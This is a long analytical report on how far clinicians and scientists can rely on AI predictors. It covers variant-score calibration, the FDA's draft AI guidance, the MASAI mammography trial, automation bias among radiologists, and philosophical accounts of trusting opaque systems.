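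Removing the variants that a program trained on doesn't solve this problem, because the older program influenced the labels themselves. AlphaMissense could benefit from that influence even though it didn't train on ClinVar. In *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, it predicted harm for 80% of the 3,550 variants that earlier computational evidence had marked as harmful. Both may be right, or they may share mistakes. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record which program a laboratory used, its version and the score, so that later tests can leave out verdicts that depended on the program being tested.

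The same genes can also appear in both the training and test data. If 95% of the known variants in one gene are harmful and only 5% in another, a program can score well just by recognizing the gene. That would be little use to a doctor, who already knows the gene and needs to know whether a particular change in it is harmful. Pejaver and colleagues removed individual training variants but not every other variant in the same genes, so they could not rule this out. AlphaMissense is less exposed to this problem because it was not trained on clinical verdicts. But it was trained on gnomAD variants as examples of harmless ones, and Bergquist and colleagues could not tell whether this explains why it flagged slightly fewer gnomAD variants than REVEL did.

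### Testing thousands of variants in cells

Laboratories can test variants directly, which gives results that don't depend on earlier predictors. In a large-scale variant assay, researchers make thousands of versions of a gene, each with one change, and put them into cells that need the gene to grow. They use DNA sequencing to count each version at the start and again some days later. The versions that have become rare are those that damaged the protein.

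*ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* used results from such assays to test AlphaMissense on BRCA1, a gene whose harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as evidence that a variant is harmful and scores of 0.65 or less as evidence that it is harmless.

| AlphaMissense score | BRCA1 variants | Likelihood ratio for harm |
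|---|---|---|
| 0.65 or less | 1,015 | 0.13 (1 in 7.5) |
| Between the two cutoffs | 78 | Not used |
| 0.75 or more | 426 | 7.0 |

Both ratios are strong enough to count as moderate evidence, and only 5% of the variants had none. This is good support for AlphaMissense, since no predictor's output could have influenced the assay results. But the cutoffs that worked for BRCA1 were far from the general ones. A BRCA1 variant that scores 0.60 is likely pathogenic by the developers' cutoff, earns no points on ClinGen's general scale, and counts as probably harmless on the scale for this gene.

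The last of those readings is probably too reassuring. The ratio of 1 in 7.5 is an average over every score up to 0.65, but for variants that scored 0.34 or less the ratio was about 1 in 24. Scores between 0.34 and 0.65 must therefore be weaker evidence than the average suggests. Pejaver and colleagues use narrow windows to avoid this problem.

Assays are an imperfect reference too. Cells in a dish may tolerate a change that causes cancer over 50 years, or die from one that a person would survive. Developers have begun to build predictors from assay data, as in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*. An assay is not an independent check on a predictor that learned from it, and a laboratory that gave points for both would count the same experiment twice.

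### One threshold for every gene and every patient

BRCA1 illustrates the main objection to general thresholds: they average over genes that differ greatly. Even if a score of 0.95 had the same likelihood ratio in every gene, the prior probability of harm would vary. Moderate evidence would give a variant a 59% chance of being harmful in a gene where 20% of rare missense variants are harmful, but about 6% in a gene where only 1% are.

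Pejaver and colleagues accept this and encourage separate thresholds for genes with enough data. Few genes have enough, because the method needs at least 100 known variants in each window of scores and the study's collection averages about six per gene. Assays can fill the gap for genes that laboratories have tested. Another approach is to pool variants from similar parts of different proteins. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* tried both gene-specific and pooled thresholds on variants that expert panels had already classified. It changed only the points for the prediction, so any change in a variant's final class came from the thresholds.

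Ancestry could matter for a similar reason. Population databases include more people of European descent than of most other backgrounds. A harmless variant that is common only in a poorly sampled group may be missing from these databases, and AlphaMissense learned to score missing variants as more likely to be harmful. Each calibration applies one set of thresholds to everyone. Measuring the effect of ancestry would take a separate calibration for each group, which would be hardest for the groups with the least data.

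Thresholds can also go out of date. Bergquist and colleagues' 2025 calibration still used the ClinVar collection from 2019, which made the new predictors comparable with the old ones but left out more than five years of classifications. The prior can change too. An earlier version of the framework assumed 10% for patients sent for testing, and some researchers still use that figure. With a 10% prior, strong evidence needs a likelihood ratio of only 18.7, instead of 33.5. Pejaver and colleagues recommend rechecking the thresholds periodically. But rechecking them very often could change a patient's result from likely pathogenic to uncertain when nobody had learned anything new about her variant.

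Despite these faults, a general threshold is much better than each laboratory's own habits or a developer's default. It limits how much weight one prediction can have, and anyone who thinks the limit is wrong can recompute it from published data.

### The FDA's draft rules for drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't set a threshold for each predictor, because companies use AI for too many different purposes. Its drug centre received over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the agency instead proposed an assessment procedure in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, so a company that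 picks a target with AlphaFold doesn't need the assessment, though it will still have to test the resulting drug.

The company starts by stating the question it wants to answer and the "context of use", meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question. It then rates the model's risk by how much the answer depends on the model (its influence) and how serious a wrong decision would be (its consequence). The draft combines these in a grid of non-numerical ratings, though people often describe the risk as influence times consequence. The draft gives two invented examples.

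| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Model's task | Predict who is at low risk of a life-threatening reaction | Check the fill level of every vial from images |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

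Next, the company plans how to show that the model is good enough for that use. It describes the model and its training data, explains how it kept the test data separate, and reports performance with confidence intervals. It also has to say how accurate the reference standard is. If people will work with the model, the test should measure how well they do together. The company then carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides with the FDA whether the model is adequate.

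If the model does not meet the standard, the company can collect more data, change the model, add safeguards or give up that use. It can also bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model. For Drug A, it might keep participants in hospital if either the model or a doctor classifies them as at risk. Like ClinGen's cap, this is meant to prevent a wrong prediction from deciding the outcome by itself.

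The procedure stops a company from validating a model for one purpose and relying on it for another. It also deals better than a fixed threshold with models that become outdated, because the company has to plan for monitoring and retesting when a model stays in use, as in a factory. But it sets no standard of proof. The draft requires stricter criteria at higher risk but doesn't specify how strict. By the formula for clean records, a company that wanted to show that fewer than 1% of Drug A's "low-risk" participants have the reaction would need 299 of them without a single case. The draft doesn't specify whether 1% would be acceptable or whether 299 participants would be enough. Unlike a genetics laboratory, which can look up how much weight to give an AlphaMissense score of 0.95, a drug company has to ask the FDA, which is why the draft urges early meetings.

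A government database still listed the FDA document as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would be a nonbinding recommendation. By July the agency had lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, as saying it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for the technology a key priority.

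European regulators are moving in the same direction. In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development, including an approach based on risk over a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The law firm McGuireWoods says in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are not formal guidance but indicate what such guidance may contain. The EMA's guidance on AI in clinical development was still in progress, according to notes it published from a June meeting (EMA, 2026).

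## What happens when doctors rely on readings whose truth emerges years later?

In its draft, the FDA asks companies how accurate their reference standard is. In breast screening, that depends on how long they wait for missed cancers to appear. If a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, and a biopsy can show whether she has cancer, so a false alarm usually comes to light within weeks. If the radiologist sees nothing, the woman has no biopsy, and a missed tumour may take two years to appear. Radiologists who use AI therefore have to decide how far to rely on it long before they can find out whether it was right.

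### How a missed cancer comes to light

Screening programmes count interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between screening rounds, because these generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The count is an imperfect measure of mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that when researchers review the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in only about 20 to 30% of cases. In the rest, the tumour may have been too faint to see or not there yet.

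Verification bias arises when the reading being evaluated determines who gets the definitive test. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. Radiologists recall 200 women, and biopsies confirm cancer in 50 of them. If only the women who had biopsies are counted, the screening's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) appears to be 100%. Two years later, 15 of the women the radiologists cleared have been diagnosed with cancer, so the measured sensitivity drops to 50 out of 65, or 77%. Another five women have tumours that nobody has found yet, so the true figure is 50 out of 70, or 71%.

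This bias can also count against an AI system when researchers test it on old mammograms. If it flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared at the time, the researchers have no biopsy to check the result against. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which tested a commercial system on more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, counted a woman as healthy if she had no cancer diagnosis within 24 months. Spotting a slow-growing tumour three years before diagnosis would therefore count as a false alarm.

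Overdiagnosis means detecting a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. The pathologist correctly finds cancer, so the case counts as a success for whoever flagged it, even though the woman gains nothing from treatment. Once surgeons have removed the tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done. Researchers can only estimate how common overdiagnosis is, by comparing large groups of women over many years.

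### How the MASAI trial sorted the mammograms

A randomised trial makes these problems easier to handle, because two large groups formed by chance should contain about the same number of hidden tumours. The Swedish trial from the first section, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part. A computer assigned each of the others to a group after her X-ray. The radiologists knew which group's X-rays they were reading, and they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

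In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the image themselves. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

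Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on mammograms scored as low-risk and miss fewer cancers on those scored as high-risk. Single reading could have led to more missed cancers, so they planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it.

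*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the full detection results. The table also includes interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
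| Recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is 9% to 51%.

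### What the interval cancers show

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the time saved, so the procedure narrowly passed. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the 12% reduction was clinically relevant. A true reduction of that size would be, but the results are also compatible with AI making no difference. Gommers and colleagues write that the trial was "not powered to show superiority", in a passage quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming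 a true reduction of 12%.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

The better-known result is that sensitivity was higher in the AI group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% in the control group. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by all those found at screening or in the following interval. For the AI group, this was 338 out of 420. The control group had only 355 cancers in total, although randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Some of the AI group's 65 extra cancers may be due to luck. The rest must be either tumours that the control group also had but nobody had yet found, or overdiagnosis.

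The result depends heavily on the explanation. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, screening with AI found 273 of 355 harmful cancers, or 77%, only 3 percentage points better than the control group. If the control group had another 65 undetected harmful cancers, its screening found 262 of 420, or 62%, and AI was better by 18 points.

Hernström and colleagues checked the types of cancer found for signs of overdiagnosis. In situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, are the usual worry because some never will. Screening with AI found 68 of them, compared with 45 without AI. About half of the increase was in high-grade cases, which are likely to become invasive, and none was in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, interprets the extra cancers as a benefit because most were small, invasive cancers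 that had not reached the lymph nodes. But of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly, and finding those early may help only some women.

The next screening rounds should help to settle this. If AI mostly found harmful tumours early, fewer should turn up later in the women screened with AI. The trial covered one round and did not measure deaths. It also used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so its results are less certain to apply to programmes that differ in these respects.

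### What the trial leaves open about a single reading

The MASAI trial gives hospitals much stronger evidence for copying its whole procedure than radiologists have for trusting the software about one woman. The interim report breaks down the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
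| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,000 |

The score is clearly good at distinguishing women who have cancer from those who don't. But a woman with a score of 10 probably doesn't have cancer, and even among the 490 women with the top 1% of scores, screening found cancer in only 136. Radiologists were told to recall all of these women except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189. They were evidently willing to overrule the software, which helps to explain why false alarms did not increase.

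The six cancers in the bottom row are a minimum. Radiologists knew that these mammograms had low scores and may have looked at them less carefully, and any tumour they missed could come to light only later. The table therefore can't show how often a low score is wrong, but earlier studies that ran the same version of the software on old mammograms give some idea. In those studies, 87 to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening received a score of 10, compared with only 45% of those that later appeared as interval cancers.

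### Radiologists who make too little of good advice

The trial's result depends on how radiologists used the software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so they used the average opinion of five specialists as the reference standard.

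The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This helped when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and harmed their accuracy when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

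Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates, using the odds and likelihood ratios that geneticists use for variants:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

For someone who combined independent evidence correctly, both weights would be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's output is ten times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The correct probability is 71%, but the formula gives 35%. Researchers call this automation neglect.

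Radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, but that alone would only have made good advice less useful. The harm came from treating the advice as independent when it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI's estimate is 30%, which taken alone looks like evidence for the condition because it is well above 10%. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, and the AI gives it less weight, which is usually a reason to go below 60%. A radiologist who treats the 30% as new evidence raises the estimate instead. In about 23% of the readings the team analysed this way, ignoring the overlap pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and accuracy on those readings fell.

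Later work supports both findings. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people a recommendation in words instead of a probability and again found that they underweighted it, especially if they were confident in their own first assessment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can do harm when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. Results also varied widely around the average, and 48% of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained the most.

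### Radiologists who follow wrong advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people follow a machine when they should not. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

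| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have led the doctors to trust the system more than it deserved. The correct and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so some of the gap could be because the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

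A pilot study from July 2026 avoids that weakness by having the same people read the same mammograms twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to assess 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images a little less closely. But when the tool marked something harmless, they did better than before, correctly clearing 39% of those cases instead of 21%.

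So the readers could reject a false alarm, which gave them a particular spot to examine, but were misled when the tool marked nothing. In screening, false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, because only the alarm leads to another test. If a tool misses 20% of cancers and readers do as badly on those as in the pilot, they miss an extra 6.4 of every 100 cancers. To make up for this, their detection rate on the other 80% has to rise by 8 percentage points. MASAI's higher detection rate suggests that the tool helped its radiologists find more cancers than it caused them to miss. The pilot's numbers can't be applied to a real clinic, since two-thirds of its cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening.

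These results are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. Their radiologists saw probabilities and studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, while the Cologne radiologists saw a single suggested category after a series of suggestions that were all correct. A person can also give advice too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong.

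### Whether trust grows and skill fades

Doctors' habits may change as they use a system over several years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking it less carefully, and the rate of agreement alone can't distinguish the two. Patient mortality did not change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

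In MASAI, the increase in detection was 20% at the interim check and 29% at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the software more as they saw biopsy results for the women they recalled. This feedback is one-sided, because radiologists soon learn when the software was right to flag a woman but wait years to learn when it was wrong to clear one. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could itself lead to over-reliance.

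Doctors may also lose the ability to work without the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and remove growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced it to point out growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

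Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which nobody can check because a missed adenoma leaves no record. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the AI pointing things out. That would matter just as much to a patient examined when the system was off, but it might be easier to reverse. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare them all without it.

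### Showing confidence and giving explanations

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities, but their decisions did not improve on average. A doctor can use calibrated scores to weigh the AI's advice correctly, but only if she also allows for the evidence that she and the AI share. The experiment's results suggest that doctors would benefit from seeing only the AI's confident outputs, although it did not test that policy.

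Explanations have had a clearer effect, both good and bad. An experiment described by RSNA compared two kinds of explanation on chest X-rays. Local explanations highlight the part of the image that led to the diagnosis, and global explanations show similar images from earlier cases.

| Explanation | Doctors' accuracy when AI was right | Doctors' accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 92.8% | 23.6% |
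| Global | 85.3% | 26.1% |

If the AI is right 90% of the time, doctors would be right in about 86% of cases with local explanations and 79% with global ones. Local explanations give better results as long as the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases. But they seem to work by making doctors quicker to agree with the AI. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said that doctors tended to trust the AI sooner with local explanations, whether or not it was right. An explanation that helped doctors judge the advice would have made them more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A highlighted patch shows which part of the image the AI relied on, which is little help in deciding whether that part is a tumour.

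### Giving AI and doctors different cases

If people combine their judgement with AI badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to decide which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to both. For one common finding on chest X-rays, the best division sent nearly all cases to the AI when a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. When a missed diagnosis cost a great deal more, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's opinion. The most accurate division led to fewer costly errors than sending every case to an unassisted radiologist, and saved about $4.90 a case in radiologists' time. Pranav Rajpurkar, a member of the team, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of AI and doctors in medicine more generally, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between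 AI and Humans*.

This division was calculated from an experiment in which no patient's diagnosis was at stake. Screening trials give some support to parts of the idea. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the study's margin for being no worse. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the studies asked different questions.

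MASAI used the score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. A programme could go further and let the software clear mammograms scoring 1 to 7 without a radiologist. In the interim results, this would have removed 76% of the mammograms from the radiologists' lists but missed at least six of the 244 cancers found. No arm of MASAI tested this approach. Still, of the remedies discussed here, only sorting the mammograms, together with scores and marks, has been shown to improve decisions in a large randomised trial.

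### Monitoring a system already in use

A hospital can monitor recalls and biopsy results every month. The sepsis alarm's failures at Michigan showed up in ordinary hospital records, but a screening programme's most important errors take longer to appear, and there are few of them to count. A programme screening 50,000 women would expect about 88 interval cancers at the control group's rate. Chance alone could move that number by about 18 either way, so the programme might not notice if a faulty update raised it by a fifth.

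Quicker measures can mislead. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7 of the software, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but there was no improvement for interval cancers, where the two figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital that looked only at cancers its radiologists had found would conclude that the update was better at detecting cancer, even though the main change was that its scores matched the radiologists' findings more often.

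Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the software on them and compare the scores with what eventually happened to each woman. Researchers would then know within days whether an update gives lower scores to known cancers. They still wouldn't know how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and the stored outcomes would carry the same verification bias, because the old version influenced who had a biopsy. To learn about the women the software clears, a programme could have a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring mammograms without seeing the score. That would find some tumours the software missed early enough to treat them, and it would keep the radiologists in practice.

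## Can reliance be justified without understanding how the system works?

A radiologist who has used Transpara for years may know how often it is right and still not know why it scored one mammogram 9 and another 2. Biologists are in the same position with AlphaFold, and geneticists with AlphaMissense. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The most defensible view is that test results can justify relying on a system nobody fully understands, provided somebody understands enough to tell which new cases the results apply to.

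### What it means for a system to be opaque

Most of the debate starts from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, which Durán and Formanek examine closely in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if human limits make it impossible for her ever to know them all. A student who doesn't know how a thermometer works can look it up, so the thermometer is opaque to her only in the first sense.

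Durán and Formanek break this knowledge into two requirements. The person must have access to every step that leads to the result and be able to check all the steps in a finite time. A programmer who knows a processor's circuits could do this for a program that prints two words on a screen, but nobody could do it for AlphaFold. A graphics processor performs at least a trillion arithmetic operations a second, and AlphaFold takes about a minute for a chain of 384 residues. Someone who checked one operation a second without stopping would need nearly two million years to check that one run.

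Checking every step of a neural network's calculation would confirm only that the computer did its sums correctly, which nobody doubts. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that a neural network is fully transparent as mathematics, since anyone with the file can read its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. But people can't explain why those numbers give the right answer. Scientists who build an ordinary computer simulation of the weather write the equations and choose how to solve them, so they know the rules even though they can't check the run. Nobody wrote the rules of a trained network, and it may not have any that a person could state.

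The philosopher Florian Boge, with Paul Grünke, adds a more extreme level, fundamental opacity, at which no one can know every relevant element. Whether neural networks are this opaque depends partly on how much interpretability research can reveal.

### Computational reliabilism

Mathematicians cannot check a statement about all whole numbers one number at a time, so they use methods such as proof by induction, which cover every case at once. Durán and Formanek want a comparable way to justify a computer's result without going through the steps that produced it. Their proposal, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, a child who sees rain through a window is justified in believing that it is raining, even though she knows nothing about the retina.

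A scientist can't see directly that a computation is reliable, so Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence. The table applies them to systems from earlier sections.

| Source of evidence | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program does what its designers intended and its results match the world | Comparing CASP predictions with unpublished structures |
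| Robustness analysis | Whether results survive changes that should not matter | Forecasting one storm with several separately trained networks |
| History of successes and failures | How earlier uses turned out | Solving 187 of 215 crystal structures with AlphaFold's help |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists find the method and results sound | Chemists going through GNoME's list of crystals |

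None of these is conclusive alone. The five networks that forecast Hurricane Lee agreed with one another and were all wrong.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* extends the theory to machine learning. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. Durán means a lasting tendency to be right. He counts as evidence for it the algorithm's record, the surrounding scientific practice, and the process by which a research community accepts or rejects the algorithm's results.

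Durán illustrates the difference with a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on the measure of discrimination described in the first section, so it would rank a criminal above a non-criminal about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, a sign that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Despite these strong technical results, Durán denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

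That verdict is surely right, but we reach it because we know that the shape of a mouth is no evidence of a crime and suspect that the network found some other difference between the two sets of photographs, not because of the performance figures. Computational reliabilism therefore depends on knowledge of the subject, though it doesn't require anyone to follow the calculation.

The phrase "most of the time" is also too weak for many decisions. The laboratory that could pay $3,000 for a check needed 94% confidence to skip it. A system that is right 60% of the time meets the definition but would be a bad basis for that decision.

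### Reliable for which cases?

Durán borrows the philosopher William Alston's description of a reliable instrument as one that would usually give favourable results "over an appropriate range of cases". It is hard to say which range is appropriate, because every new case belongs to many groups at once and the system may have a different success rate in each. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

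Suppose a team has tested a structure predictor on 1,000 proteins, and a biologist's protein sits in a membrane and has only 12 known relatives. These invented results all apply to it:

| Group of test proteins | Correct predictions | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90–94% |
| Membrane proteins | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| Fewer than 30 known relatives | 24 of 40 | 60% | 43–75% |
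| Membrane proteins with fewer than 30 relatives | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28–99% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the last row, because five proteins are too few for reliable statistics, but it doesn't settle which of the two rows above it she should use. If she narrowed the group to her own protein, she would have no statistics.

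She could also invent endless other groups, such as proteins whose names begin with M, but she ignores that one because a protein's name has nothing to do with how it folds. She takes the number of relatives seriously because AlphaFold relies on related sequences, and 12 relatives give it little information. So she should lean towards the 60%. To reach that conclusion, she needed to know what information the system uses, but she didn't need to follow its arithmetic.

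When nobody has this kind of knowledge, users discover they chose the wrong reference class when predictions fail. Chemists learned how badly AlphaFold 3 does on unfamiliar drug molecules only because a team sorted the test cases by their resemblance to the training data. Confidence scores help because they sort predictions into groups whose error rates people can measure. But a score's meaning can also change from one set of cases to another, as it did when researchers applied an existing ipTM correction to a new collection of complexes.

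### Whether anyone can answer for what a network has learned

Computational reliabilism treats justification as a relation between one person and one process. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects that research teams divide up the work, and members often lack the expertise to check one another, so they have to trust their colleagues. She means trust in a demanding sense that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. A team can hold a colleague who invents data to account for betraying its trust, but a climber can't do the same with a rope that snaps.

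On this view, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody does understand it and takes responsibility for it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen argues that a neural network doesn't meet this condition because its own developers don't know what it has learned. She describes a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture, for reasons that weren't entirely clear. A network may also contain value judgements, such as which mistakes are more acceptable, that no person made or can defend. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well, but says they leave out responsibility.

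*Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters, 2024) first replies by distinguishing two meanings of taking responsibility for a system. On the stricter meaning, a person must understand everything relevant that happens inside the system. On the looser one, she must be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks the stricter meaning is too demanding. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't understand the child's brain. Scientists don't have full insight into their own thinking either, so under the stricter meaning no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions.

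In a May 2024 response, which Peters (2024) quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen wrote that a researcher has to be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind an individual classification. In her view, scientists can publish what others need to evaluate their conclusions, even if their private thinking was murky, but software that produces an explanation after the fact does not let anyone check whether a network's choices were acceptable. She added that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its claims.

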